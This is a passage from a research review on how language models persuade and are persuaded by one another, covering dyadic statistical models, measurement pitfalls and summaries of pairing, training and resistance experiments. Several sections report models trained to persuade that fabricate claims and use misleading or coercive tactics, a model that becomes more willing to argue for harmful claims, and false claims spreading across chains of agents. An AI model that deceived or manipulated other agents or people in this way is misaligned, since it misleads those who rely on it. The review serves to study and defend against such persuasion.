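A logistic model avoids this by adding effects to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. Log-odds can take any value, and they always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. Item response theory, which educational researchers use to analyze exams, uses logistic models. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses the same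 formula to compare language models that mark exam answers.

Gin and colleagues combine item response theory with the social relations model. In their dyadic model, ability becomes the sum of one person's tendency to act, the partner's tendency to elicit the action, and a pair effect. For persuasion, where the action is giving in on claim *k*, the equation is:

log-odds(*j* gives in to *i* on *k*) = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + g<sub>ij</sub> − d<sub>k</sub>

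The claim-difficulty term, d<sub>k</sub>, keeps the model from underrating a persuader that had to defend less plausible claims. Testing each pair on several claims also provides repeated measurements, which let researchers separate pair effects from noise. When Gin and colleagues applied the model to speed-dating data, they found mutual attraction that the two people's individual traits did not fully explain.

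Pair effects can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the log-odds of success are always 1 higher for one persuader than for another. With a resistant persuadee, this difference raises the success rate from 50% to 73%, and with an easy one from 90% to 96%. An analysis of percentages would show a pair effect, because the stronger persuader leads by 23 points in one case and 6 in the other, but an analysis of log-odds would show none. Researchers who report a large pair share should check whether it remains large on a different scale.

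Yes-or-no data also cannot determine the scale of the effects. If every effect and all the noise doubled, each persuadee would still give in on the same occasions. Koster and colleagues use a closely related model, with the normal distribution in place of the logistic, and set the variance of the combined pair effect and noise to 1. The persuader's share of the variance is then σ<sub>a</sub>² / (σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>b</sub>² + 1), where σ<sub>a</sub>² and σ<sub>b</sub>² are the variances of the persuader and persuadee effects.

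### When effects multiply

If a statistical model multiplies persuasiveness by susceptibility, as livestock disease models multiply infectivity by susceptibility, then doubling every persuasiveness score and halving every susceptibility score leaves its predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to set the scale of one trait themselves.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the solution is the same as before. In *Estimating individuals’ genetic and non-genetic effects underlying infectious disease transmission*, Pooley, Marion and colleagues (2020) give the population one average transmission rate and express each animal's traits as deviations that average zero. An animal with a susceptibility of 0.1 is about 10% more susceptible than average. A study of language models could report its results in the same way, but it would also need to report the average rate to show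 absolute persuasiveness.

To describe patterns among the pair effects, Hoff adds a term that multiplies hidden characteristics of the two parties. For example, the term might multiply how heavily a persuader relies on citations by how strongly a persuadee responds to them. If such a term explains most of the pair effects, researchers can predict how two models will interact before testing them together, provided each has been tested with enough other partners.

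### Ceilings and starting beliefs

A persuadee that already agrees with a claim cannot move much closer to it. Suppose model A in the worked example starts at 0.3 on a scale that ends at 1. No persuader can move it by more than 0.7, which is the shift that C achieved. C might have moved A further on a longer scale. If so, the ceiling would make C look less persuasive than it is, and some of the missing persuasion would show up as a pair effect between C and A.

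Bozdag and colleagues handle this by dividing each change in agreement by the largest possible change in that direction. Their persuadees rate agreement from 1 to 5, so a rise from 2 to 3 covers one of three available points and scores 0.33, while a rise from 4 to 5 scores 1. A drop from 4 to 3 scores −0.33.

This makes starting positions more comparable, but it can make random variation look like persuasion. If a persuadee that starts at 4 is equally likely to move up or down by one point, its average score is (1 − 0.33)/2, or about +0.33. With the same odds, one that starts at 2 averages −0.33. Yet neither persuadee's rating changes on average. Researchers can detect the problem by scoring conversations with no persuasive message in the same way. Bozdag and colleagues fix the persuadee's opening message and rating for each claim, so all the persuaders have the same starting point. Comparisons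 between persuadees can still be distorted if some models begin closer to agreement than others.

Laustsen and colleagues measure the change in how often a model gives the other model's answer. If a model already gives that answer in four runs out of ten, its rate can rise by only 0.6. When a wavering model meets a consistent one, they therefore rescale the result to make a complete change count as 1. They also weight every combination of starting positions equally, including rare ones, so their scores are not averages over the disagreements that would arise naturally if the same models worked together.

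They also count movement toward the other model's answer separately from movement away from it (backfire). Otherwise, a model that moves strongly in both directions could look unmoved. But measuring persuasiveness as an average effect requires combining the two.

### What a fixed panel can measure

Many tests use the same persuadee, or the same panel of persuadees, for every persuader. These tests can't estimate how susceptible the persuaders are, because the persuaders never receive a message. A test that uses a fixed set of arguments can show which persuadees give in to those arguments most often, but not how well those persuadees would argue.

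A fixed panel measures only one of the traits, and the result depends on who is in the panel. With B as the only persuadee in the worked example, B and C tie at 0.5 and A scores 0.2. With A as the only persuadee, A scores 0.6 and overtakes B. Testing with one persuadee cannot separate a persuader's general ability from its pair effect with that persuadee. A larger panel averages over more pair effects, so each one affects the score less.

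Real judges can also disagree about how persuasive a model is. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) scored models that debated in front of a judge. They used Elo ratings, the logistic system that ranks chess players, and set Claude 2.1's rating to zero. Different model judges produced different ratings from the same debates.

Dementaviciute and colleagues chose a fixed persuadee over a tournament partly because a model's tournament score depends on which other models take part. With a fixed persuadee, adding a new persuader leaves the existing scores unchanged, but all the scores depend on the choice of persuadee.

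The choice of persuadee seems to have mattered little for the rankings in the two tests repeated with a second persuadee. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83, close to the 0.85 and 0.72 from rerunning part of each test with the original persuadee. Changing the persuadee therefore altered the order about as much as ordinary noise did. The gaps between models could still differ even when the rankings are similar, and two persuadees are a small sample.

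Scores from a crossed design also depend on which models are in the panel. If model A is removed as a persuadee in the worked example, the persuaders' averages become 0.15, 0.35 and 0.40, and C's lead over B falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Research groups that test different panels can connect their results by including some of the same models. Sharing several models is better than sharing one, because any pair effect involving a single shared model would distort the whole comparison.

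## What experiments that pair models with one another have found

One of the earliest experiments to test the same language models as both persuaders and persuadees used moral dilemmas. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, gave eight models 100 scenarios, each with two possible actions and no clearly right one. The persuadee chose an action, the persuader argued for the other action in a four-turn conversation, and the persuadee chose again. The models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B switched in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched less often.

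Haiku's susceptibility depended on the dilemma. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with it, the probability that Haiku would choose a given action changed by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios, but by only 0.06 in scenarios with a clear answer. This measure does not show the direction of the change, and the researchers did not subtract the change that occurs without any argument. A model that wavers on hard dilemmas would therefore look persuadable even if nobody argued with it. Later experiments that measured direction also found that susceptibility varied more than persuasiveness.

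### Persuade Me If You Can

Persuade Me If You Can, a framework by Bozdag and colleagues, pairs a persuader model with a persuadee model. The persuadee first gives its opinion of a claim and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argues for the claim, with instructions to do so regardless of its own view and not to switch sides. It does not receive the ratings. The persuader sends one message in the short version and up to four in the long version, which ends early if the persuadee's rating reaches 5. The persuadee then receives the claim again and gives a final rating.

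The score for a conversation, called normalized change in agreement, is the share of the available change that took place. On a scale that ends at 5, a move from 2 to 4 scores 2/3. A model's persuasiveness is its average score as the persuader, and its susceptibility is its average score as the model being persuaded.

Bozdag and colleagues had models try to persuade one another of 961 debatable claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions, such as that Canada is part of the United Kingdom. Five models served as both persuader and target. They ranked in much the same order as persuaders whether the claims were debatable or false, and whether they sent one message or several. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the strongest, and Claude 3 Haiku was the weakest. Extra messages made every persuader more effective, though for most the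 first two messages had the largest effect.

The order of the persuadees changed much more. With one message about a debatable claim, GPT-4o was the hardest to persuade and Llama 3.3 70B the easiest. With several messages, Haiku became the easiest, and GPT-4o was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o mini. With false answers, the two GPT models were again the most resistant, by a margin of more than 50% over the next model. Bozdag and colleagues presented the work at a conference in May 2026, and the conference program describes susceptibility as a distinct property that existing safety tests do not capture. The results support that, but a single susceptibility score would have misled someone who tested GPT-4o on one kind of claim and used it on another.

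The 2026 revision of the paper added four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, which was both the strongest persuader and the hardest to persuade on both kinds of claim. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work in which such models were harder to persuade. But o4-mini differs from the other models in many other ways, so its results cannot show that reasoning was the cause.

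Most models were more persuasive when they rated themselves as supporting the claim. Carro and colleagues found the same in their debates, but in both cases the reason may be that the persuadees share the persuader's opinions.

### How far to trust the ratings

All these results depend on the persuadees' ratings of their own agreement. To check their consistency, Bozdag and colleagues asked each persuadee to rate the same claims five more times, with no argument in between. The ratings from four of the models barely varied. Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent, and its original rating matched its most common later one only 16% of the time. The scores do not subtract changes that would have happened without an argument, so Llama 3.1 8B's susceptibility probably includes a good deal of noise.

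Twelve graduate students also read 125 of the conversations and judged whether the persuadee agreed, disagreed or was neutral after each turn. Their judgments matched the model's own rating 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63.

A further check had the persuadee choose among written statements of its position after the conversation. On debatable claims, the choice and the rating fell on the same side at least 92% of the time for every model. On false answers, the match varied widely:

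| Persuadee | Choice and rating on the same side |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Haiku, which looked much easier to mislead than the GPT models, also gave the least reliable ratings. In one conversation, Llama 70B reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, but its written answer said only that the claim could be a funny way to start a lesson about nutrition. If most of the mismatches are like this one, the real difference between Llama and GPT-4o is smaller than the gap in their ratings. There is probably still some difference, because in another test, where models had to pick the answer to the original question, most of those that had reported agreeing with a false answer also picked it.

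### When the persuader gives in

Some of the misleading ratings arose because the persuader changed its position. In one conversation, Haiku had to argue that a watched pot never boils. Llama 3.3 70B objected that watching has no effect on the water. Haiku conceded that the claim was "too absolute" and proposed that watching only makes the wait feel longer. Llama agreed with this, and its rating rose to complete support. When the software restated the original claim, the rating fell to complete opposition.

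The final question corrected Llama's score, but the conversation still counts as Haiku failing to persuade. Haiku failed at least partly because it was itself easy to persuade. When the persuader reads the persuadee's objections, its persuasiveness score therefore partly reflects its own susceptibility. This could make persuasive models look hard to persuade even if skill at arguing were unrelated to resistance. Researchers could check for this by counting how often each persuader abandons its claim, and by comparing persuaders only in conversations where they kept to it.

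### One exchange between models that disagree

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open models on three tasks: detecting sarcasm, answering yes-or-no common-sense questions, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the first round, each model answered alone and wrote a short explanation. In the second, the persuadee saw its own answer and explanation beside those of a persuader that disagreed, and answered again. The persuader could not give in, because it had written its message before the exchange began.

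The influence score is the rise in how often the persuadee gives the persuader's answer, rescaled where necessary so that a complete change counts as 1. The largest model from each of four families met every other one and a copy of itself. These are their averages, with copies included:

| Model | Persuasiveness: sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment | Susceptibility: sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
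|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Google's Gemma was by far the easiest model to persuade, although it had seemed confident when answering alone. On the sarcasm task, it had given the same answer in all ten solo runs for 98% of the texts. Across models and tasks, more consistent models tended to be more susceptible, with a rank correlation of 0.61. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small one was often just as persuasive, though small Qwen models had little effect on large ones.

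The scores count only movement toward the persuader's answer, so they leave out backfire, where the persuadee moves away from it. On average, this happened in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment, and in more than 40% for some pairs. Qwen backfired most strongly on all three tasks, so its low susceptibility scores partly reflect movement away from the persuader and not just steadiness. A persuadee can backfire only if it sometimes gave the persuader's answer to begin with, because otherwise it can't give that answer any less often.

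A high score here is also not necessarily a fault, because input from another model tended to make answers more accurate on sarcasm, the hardest task, though less accurate on sentiment.

### How much each side contributes

Across the twelve combinations of model and task, the standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness. Laustsen and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the model being persuaded than on the one persuading it. But both standard deviations mix differences between models with differences between tasks. For example, gpt-oss-20b's susceptibility was 0.28 on sarcasm and 0.69 on sentiment, and this difference within a single model increases the standard deviation for susceptibility.

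A cleaner comparison takes each task separately and divides the variation among the sixteen pairings, as in the worked example with models A, B and C. The paper does not report this split, but it follows from the detailed results in its appendix:

| Task | Persuadee | Persuader | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 71% | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Sentiment | 78% | 16% | 6% |

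Within each task, differences in susceptibility account for four to five times as much of the variation as differences in persuasiveness. Separating the tasks therefore strengthens the original conclusion.

The paper also concludes that persuasion patterns are specific to each pairing and cannot be inferred from the models' individual properties. This is true of size and consistency, but adding the persuading model's average persuasiveness on a task to the other model's average susceptibility reproduces most of the results. Except when a model is paired with its own copy, no sarcasm score differs from this additive prediction by more than about 0.14.

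Even some of the 15% on sarcasm has causes other than how particular models interact. The additive model predicts that gpt-oss-20b will move Gemma by 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1. The actual score of 0.89 therefore counts as a negative pair effect, although the ceiling is enough to explain it. About two-fifths of the pair variation comes from a single result, gpt-oss-20b's effect on its own copy, which was 0.67 where the additive model predicts 0.41. A model might be especially easily persuaded by its own reasoning, but the choice of texts may be responsible instead, because copies could disagree only on texts that the model had already answered both ways.

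Four models are a small sample, and all were compressed to run on less hardware. A different set of models would give different shares. If all four had been about as easy to persuade as Llama and Qwen, for instance, the persuadee's share would have been much smaller.

### What the persuadee can see of its own answer

Laustsen and colleagues then changed the second-round prompt for Llama and Qwen on the sarcasm task. In one version, they removed the persuadee's earlier answer and explanation. In another, they kept both models' answers but removed the explanations.

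| Second-round prompt | Qwen's influence on Llama | Llama's influence on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Without the persuadee's own earlier answer | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Without explanations | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Qwen looks much harder to persuade than Llama in the standard version, but easier when neither model's own earlier answer is in its context. Qwen's backfire also almost disappears. Most of Qwen's resistance to Llama therefore came from having its earlier answer in the context. Llama's score stayed the same, so researchers can't correct for the prompt by adding a fixed amount to every model's susceptibility.

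This has large practical consequences because software designers decide what an agent sees. An agent that forms its own view before reviewing another's work is in the standard condition, while one that reviews the work without first forming a view is closer to the condition without an earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis also found that set-up mattered in their appeal cases. Showing GPT-5.1 its earlier verdict made it firmer, but showing Claude models theirs was associated with much more yielding.

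Another variation swapped the two models' answers and explanations, so that the persuadee saw the persuader's labeled as its own and its own labeled as the persuader's. Llama's influence score on gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.11 to 0.39, as gpt-oss-20b moved toward the answer attributed to Llama, which was really its own. Gpt-oss-20b's score on Llama fell from 0.58 to 0.43. Both models leaned toward gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, whichever model it was attributed to. Gpt-oss-20b's explanations averaged 23 words and gave reasons, while Llama's averaged seven and often just asserted the answer.

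This suggests one way the two traits could be linked. When a model can see its own earlier explanation, it weighs that explanation against the persuader's. A model that writes convincing explanations would then be both more persuasive and harder to persuade. Researchers could test this by repeating the whole round robin with the persuadee's earlier explanation left out of the prompt, which should weaken the link.

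### Whether persuasive models are harder to persuade

Gemma and gpt-oss-20b were both effective persuaders, but on sarcasm Gemma's susceptibility was 0.89 and gpt-oss-20b's was 0.28, so persuasiveness does not determine susceptibility. It is much harder to establish whether the two traits tend to go together across models.

Laustsen and colleagues report that, within a pair, the more influential model tends to be the less susceptible one. This must be true whenever the two scores differ. If Qwen moves Llama by 0.53 and Llama moves Qwen by 0.13, then Qwen is both the better persuader and the harder to persuade. Only averages over several partners can show whether persuasiveness and susceptibility are related. In the table of four models, the correlation between them is about −0.2 on sarcasm, −0.6 on common sense and +0.3 on sentiment, but four models are too few for even the signs of these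 correlations to be reliable.

*AREG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim, 2026) tested eight somewhat newer models in a game about money. The persuader plays a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and has up to ten turns to get as much as it can from a persuadee, which has $100 and is told to lose as little of it as possible. A third model counts only firm, unconditional promises to pay. Every model played every other one five times in each role, for 280 games in total, and received separate Elo ratings for persuasion and resistance.

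DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first of the eight models at persuading and fifth at resisting persuasion. GPT-5.2 ranked fifth at persuading and first at resisting, losing on average no more than about a tenth of its money to any opponent. The rank correlation between persuasion and resistance was 0.33, or −0.33 between persuasiveness and susceptibility. With so few models, the standard error is about 0.38, so the result is compatible with no relationship between persuasiveness and susceptibility, a fairly strong negative one, or a weak positive one.

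In the game, resistance ratings again varied more than persuasion ratings, with standard deviations of 56 and 24 points. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to short classification tasks or older models. However, whether a persuadee pays is an imperfect measure of what it believes, because it can think that the charity is genuine and still keep its money, as its instructions require.

Only one of these experiments found that models which persuaded well also tended to be easily persuaded. Roy (2025) calls this the "persuader–persuadable duality" in a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*. Roy paired nine small models that played invented people, such as a Ghanaian fisherman and a Russian computer scientist, and had them argue about tweets on the war in Ukraine.

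The score Roy used makes this result hard to interpret. It measures how much the persuadee's answers to five questions about a tweet change after an argument, regardless of direction, so a persuadee that became more convinced of the opposite view would count as persuaded. The persuader could also choose to argue for or against the tweet, so there was no fixed position for the persuadee to move toward. The result may show that some models both cause and undergo large changes, but it is weak evidence that good persuaders are easy to persuade.

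The studies may disagree as much because of their methods as because of their models. Letting the persuader give in, or showing the persuadee its own explanation, lowers the correlation between persuasiveness and susceptibility. Including pairs in which a model faces a copy of itself can raise it. The evidence so far gives no reason to assume that a persuasive model is either resistant to persuasion or especially susceptible to it.

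### Stability and pair effects

Persuasiveness is closer to being a stable trait than susceptibility is. The strongest and weakest persuaders in Persuade Me If You Can stayed the same across topics and numbers of messages, and Llama was the weakest persuader on all three of Laustsen and colleagues' tasks. The ranks in between were less stable, with Gemma third on common sense and first on sentiment. Comparing persuaders on the same panel of persuadees also makes their order look steadier than their absolute effects. If every persuadee becomes easier to persuade on a new topic, all the persuaders' scores rise and their order stays the same.

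The evidence is against giving each model a single susceptibility score. Some differences carry over between tasks, since Gemma was the easiest to persuade on every one. But gpt-oss-20b went from the hardest of the four to persuade on sarcasm to the second easiest on sentiment, GPT-4o lost its lead in longer conversations, and Qwen and Llama changed places when the prompt left out their earlier answers. A useful score would have to be reported with the kind of claim, the number of messages and what the persuadee could see. Susceptibility also accounts for most of the variation in outcomes, so its instability matters more than any instability in persuasiveness.

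The evidence better supports the condition that pair effects be small, at least for the four models with full results on a single exchange. Long conversations give particular models more chance to influence each other, as Haiku and Llama did when discussing the watched pot. There is a hint of this in the money game, where the share of its money that a model gave up varied across opponents by about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but by 41 for Mixtral and Qwen3. Some of that difference is to be expected when a model gives almost nothing to anyone, and an analysis on the log-odds scale would show how much remains.

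## Whether one trait can be changed without the other

Comparing different models is a weak way to test whether persuasiveness and susceptibility can vary independently. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differ in size, training data, safety training and much else, and any of these differences could create or hide a link between the traits. An intervention, such as switching a feature on or giving a model extra training, changes only one thing about the model.

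A proper test measures both traits before and after the intervention, with the same claims and the same partners. The partners should be models that the intervention does not change, so that the comparison isolates the altered model. The test also has to cover both training a model to persuade and training it to resist persuasion, because the second might change how well it persuades even if the first does not change its susceptibility.

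### Switching reasoning on and showing it

*Reasoning or Rambling?* comes closest to this test. Three of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, can be set to write out their reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer. The researchers treated each setting as a separate participant and added four other models, making ten participants that tried to persuade one another. The persuader wrote a message arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question that the persuadee had answered correctly. On debatable claims, it argued for a smaller change of position, such as from support to neutral.

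Thinking made persuadees harder to mislead. On the factual questions, it reduced the share of wrong answers they adopted by an average of 3.4 percentage points when persuaders sent only their argument, and by 10.4 points when persuaders also sent their thinking.

Including a persuader model's thinking in its message raised its success rate by 21 points on average. Turning thinking on but keeping it hidden lowered the success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan.

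The researchers call this combination "persuasion duality" because reasoning seems to strengthen both persuasion and resistance, though the two effects come from different changes. Thinking before answering makes a model more resistant, while it becomes more persuasive because the software passes its thinking to the other model. If a developer switches thinking on and keeps the text private, the model gains most or all of the extra resistance, and its persuasiveness changes little or even drops.

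The added text doesn't have to contain reasoning. With Hunyuan as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee, the researchers replaced Hunyuan's thinking with other material:

| Text sent with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
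| Gemini's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

In another test, stating the conclusion once among filler text worked about as well as repeating it ten times. Gemini's thinking may have worked poorly because it conflicted with the accompanying argument.

The researchers swapped the text after Hunyuan had written its message, so the swap could not affect how Hunyuan responds to others. It raised persuasiveness by up to 25 points and did not change susceptibility. This separates the two traits in the whole system, meaning the model together with the software that formats its messages. Testing whether they can be separated inside the model is harder and requires changing the model itself.

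How much thinking protects a model may also depend on the persuader. In a smaller test on debatable claims, Qwen2.5-7B moved Hunyuan 53% of the available distance with thinking on and 87% with it off. With three other persuaders, thinking changed the result by 4 points or less.

### When one agent has to do both

The same researchers tested chains in which model A argues with model B, and B then argues with model C for whatever answer B now holds. To pass on a false claim, B has to accept it and then convince C, so both B's susceptibility and its persuasiveness affect whether the claim spreads.

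On factual questions, claims often became less persuasive when passed along a chain of models. Qwen3-32B misled Hunyuan 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time when the claim had to pass through Llama 3 8B. The researchers suggest that Llama failed to reconstruct the argument. Some loss is likely anyway because both steps have to succeed. If each step works half the time, the chain works only a quarter of the time.

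On debatable claims, persuasion through a chain of agents sometimes worked better than a direct attempt. Llama 3 8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in 10.9% of direct attempts, 23.5% of attempts with one intermediate agent, 31.7% with two and 21.2% with three. Swapping the order of the two intermediate agents lowered the two-agent rate from 31.7% to 22.2%. The researchers suggest that an intermediate agent may restate an argument in a style that suits the final target. The intermediate agents may also have been better persuaders than Llama.

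Turning on thinking in a middle agent could therefore either slow or speed up the spread of a false claim. The agent would accept the claim less often, but if the software forwarded its thinking, it would be more convincing when it did accept.

### Training a model to persuade

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response receives a score, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers can train a persuader by using the change in a persuadee's belief as the score.

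In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small models to persuade by having them argue against Qwen2.5-7B. Training increased the average shift in agreement produced by Llama 3.2 3B from 12.4 to 21.8 points on a 100-point scale. A version that also received a list of likely objections and an estimate of how far the persuadee agreed with each produced a shift of 24.4 points. On the same test, GPT-4o produced a shift of 12.5 points, and DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 200 times as many parameters as the Llama model, produced 17.0.

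Some of what a persuader learns may apply only to its training partner. After the basic training, Qwen2.5 3B became more persuasive to the persuadee it had trained with and to Llama 3.1, but less persuasive to Microsoft's Phi-4. On one set of claims, its effect on Phi-4 fell from 23.2 points to 16.8. A before-and-after test that used only the training partner would not have shown this decline.

Other researchers have varied what they reward. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a 3B model for improving on the persuadee's starting position, and found that the gains carried over to other persuadees. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes rewarding the persuader after every turn by the change in the persuadee's belief, because a single verdict at the end could reflect either skill or luck.

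Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, the better response was an argument that had convinced the listener of a false claim, and the worse one was a failed argument for the same claim. The arguments used eleven tactics, including flattery, appeals to authority and repetition. After training, three open models succeeded more often with most of the tactics, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

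Han and colleagues, like Cheng and You, evaluated their trained models as persuaders but did not measure their susceptibility. The preference-optimization researchers tested their models in both roles before training, but judged the training by how often the persuader succeeded. These experiments show that developers can make a model more persuasive, but not how doing so affects its susceptibility.

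Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide a hint in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained two Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them for raising a model juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a juror that started at 10%, the 4B model raised this belief by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of claims it made up rose from about one per trial to more than six.

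The researchers then gave the models the real evidence and asked whether these invented claims were true. As training progressed, the models accepted the same false claims as fact more often. They also made more mistakes when asked while playing the prosecutor than when asked separately.

Training for persuasion made the models worse at spotting falsehoods, which could make them easier to mislead. But Wei and colleagues did not measure susceptibility, since nobody tried to convince the models that the claims were true.

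Two further interventions suggest that recognizing false claims and avoiding making them are separate skills. Training the models to detect fabrications while they learned to persuade made detection nearly perfect, but the models used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Penalizing these tactics cut their number by more than half without significantly improving detection. It also left the models much less persuasive than those trained without a penalty.

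Training can also change how often a model tries to persuade, which is distinct from both traits. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that a model trained only on truthful arguments for harmless claims became more likely to argue for harmful claims. Tests run before and after training should record these attempts separately.

### Training a model to resist

Huang and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training on the kinds of messages that had misled the models. GPT-4o mini kept 98.6% of its correct answers afterward, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, even when trained on their own failures.

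Those gains may come partly from models rejecting every argument, good or bad. Persuasion-balanced training, a method from 2024, rewards a model both for resisting bad arguments and for accepting good ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended it to longer conversations and to questions about safety.

Tan and colleagues used preference optimization on Llama 3.1 8B. One version learned only from examples where the better response rebutted a misleading argument. The other, which they call Holistic DPO, also learned from examples where the better response accepted a valid correction. They compared both with the original model and with a prompt telling it to be cautious and critical. These are the shares of answers that changed after three persuasive messages:

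| Version | General knowledge: errors corrected | General knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: errors corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained for balance | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Training only for resistance produced a model that hardly ever changes its answers. Balanced training did much better on safety questions, where the percentage of corrections accepted minus the percentage of right answers abandoned rose from −23 points to +56. On general knowledge, this difference rose only from 2 points to 16, and the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers.

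The difference between the two subjects may reflect what the model learned about the answers. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions but stayed at about 37% on general knowledge. A model that has learned which answers are safe can reject a bad argument without weighing it. The training and test conversations used the same seven persuasion techniques, so the results may not hold against a persuader who uses other techniques.

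Instructions can make models harder to mislead without any training. *Reasoning or Rambling?* tested a prompt that told the models being persuaded to identify misleading statements in the message, explain why these should not affect their answer, and then decide from their own knowledge. With this prompt, several models adopted fewer wrong answers. Part of the benefit may come from the extra writing, because the normal prompt allowed only a one-letter answer. The paper acknowledges that the instruction can also suppress useful changes of mind, and that a persuader could adapt to it.

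None of these three studies tested whether the more resistant model had become a better or worse persuader. With the prompt, an agent should argue as before if the software gives it the instruction only while it reads other agents' messages, but it might not if the instruction is always in its context.

### Whether general capability drives both traits

A more capable model might be better at both arguing and recognizing bad arguments. Persuasiveness and susceptibility would then depend on the same ability, and a developer could not change one without changing the other.

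If capability is the only cause of both traits, and their relationship is roughly linear, then any training that changes one must change the other in a fixed proportion. For example, if an increase in capability raises persuasiveness by 6 points and lowers susceptibility by 12, then any training that raises persuasiveness by 6 points must also lower susceptibility by 12. Training that changed the traits in a different proportion would show that something other than capability is involved.

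Existing results show that persuasiveness and susceptibility to persuasion can each shift substantially while ordinary measures of ability stay nearly the same. Preference optimization raised persuasiveness with little change in general knowledge. Training only for resistance cut the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 97% to 7%, while its initial accuracy on those general-knowledge questions went from 37.4% to 36.5%.

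Capability may still affect susceptibility more than persuasiveness. *Reasoning or Rambling?* ordered its ten participants by mathematical ability and found that the weaker ones were generally easier to persuade but not clearly worse at persuading. The questions were fairly easy, which may have left little room for a strong persuader to stand out. Larger models are also not always harder to persuade, as the Qwen results from Huang and colleagues showed.

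Even with capability ruled out, the two traits could have another common cause. Training a model to resist persuasion might also make it more persuasive, because it would stop conceding its own claim halfway through a conversation, as Claude 3 Haiku did when arguing about the watched pot. The resistant version of Llama could have become more persuasive in this way without becoming more capable.

To test whether one trait can be changed without the other, researchers could train one copy of a model to persuade, a second to resist false claims while accepting true ones, a third to do both, and a fourth on unrelated tasks for the same length of time. The fourth copy would show how much any extra training changes the traits. Every copy would then try to persuade the same unaltered models, respond to true and false claims from the same unaltered persuaders, and take the same tests of general ability.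 Researchers would need to count refusals separately.

If capability or firmness links the traits, the copy trained only to persuade should also become harder to mislead, and the copy trained only to resist should also become more persuasive. If the traits are separable, each copy should change mainly in the trait it was trained for.

The experiment would have to be large enough to show that one trait hardly changed. With 1,000 independent trials before training and 1,000 after, and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. A margin of 2 points requires about 5,000 trials before training and 5,000 after.

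## Whether traits measured in pairs predict what a group comes to believe

An experiment on pairs measures how one persuader affects one persuadee. In a group, an agent hears from several others at once while their views are also changing, and views the agent passed on earlier come back to it. Predicting what the group comes to believe requires a formula that combines persuasive reach and susceptibility. The two standard formulas were developed for people, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether conversations among language models follow them.

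### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simpler model in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, and in every round the agent replaces it with a weighted average of other agents' opinions and possibly its own. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents, the group normally reaches full agreement.

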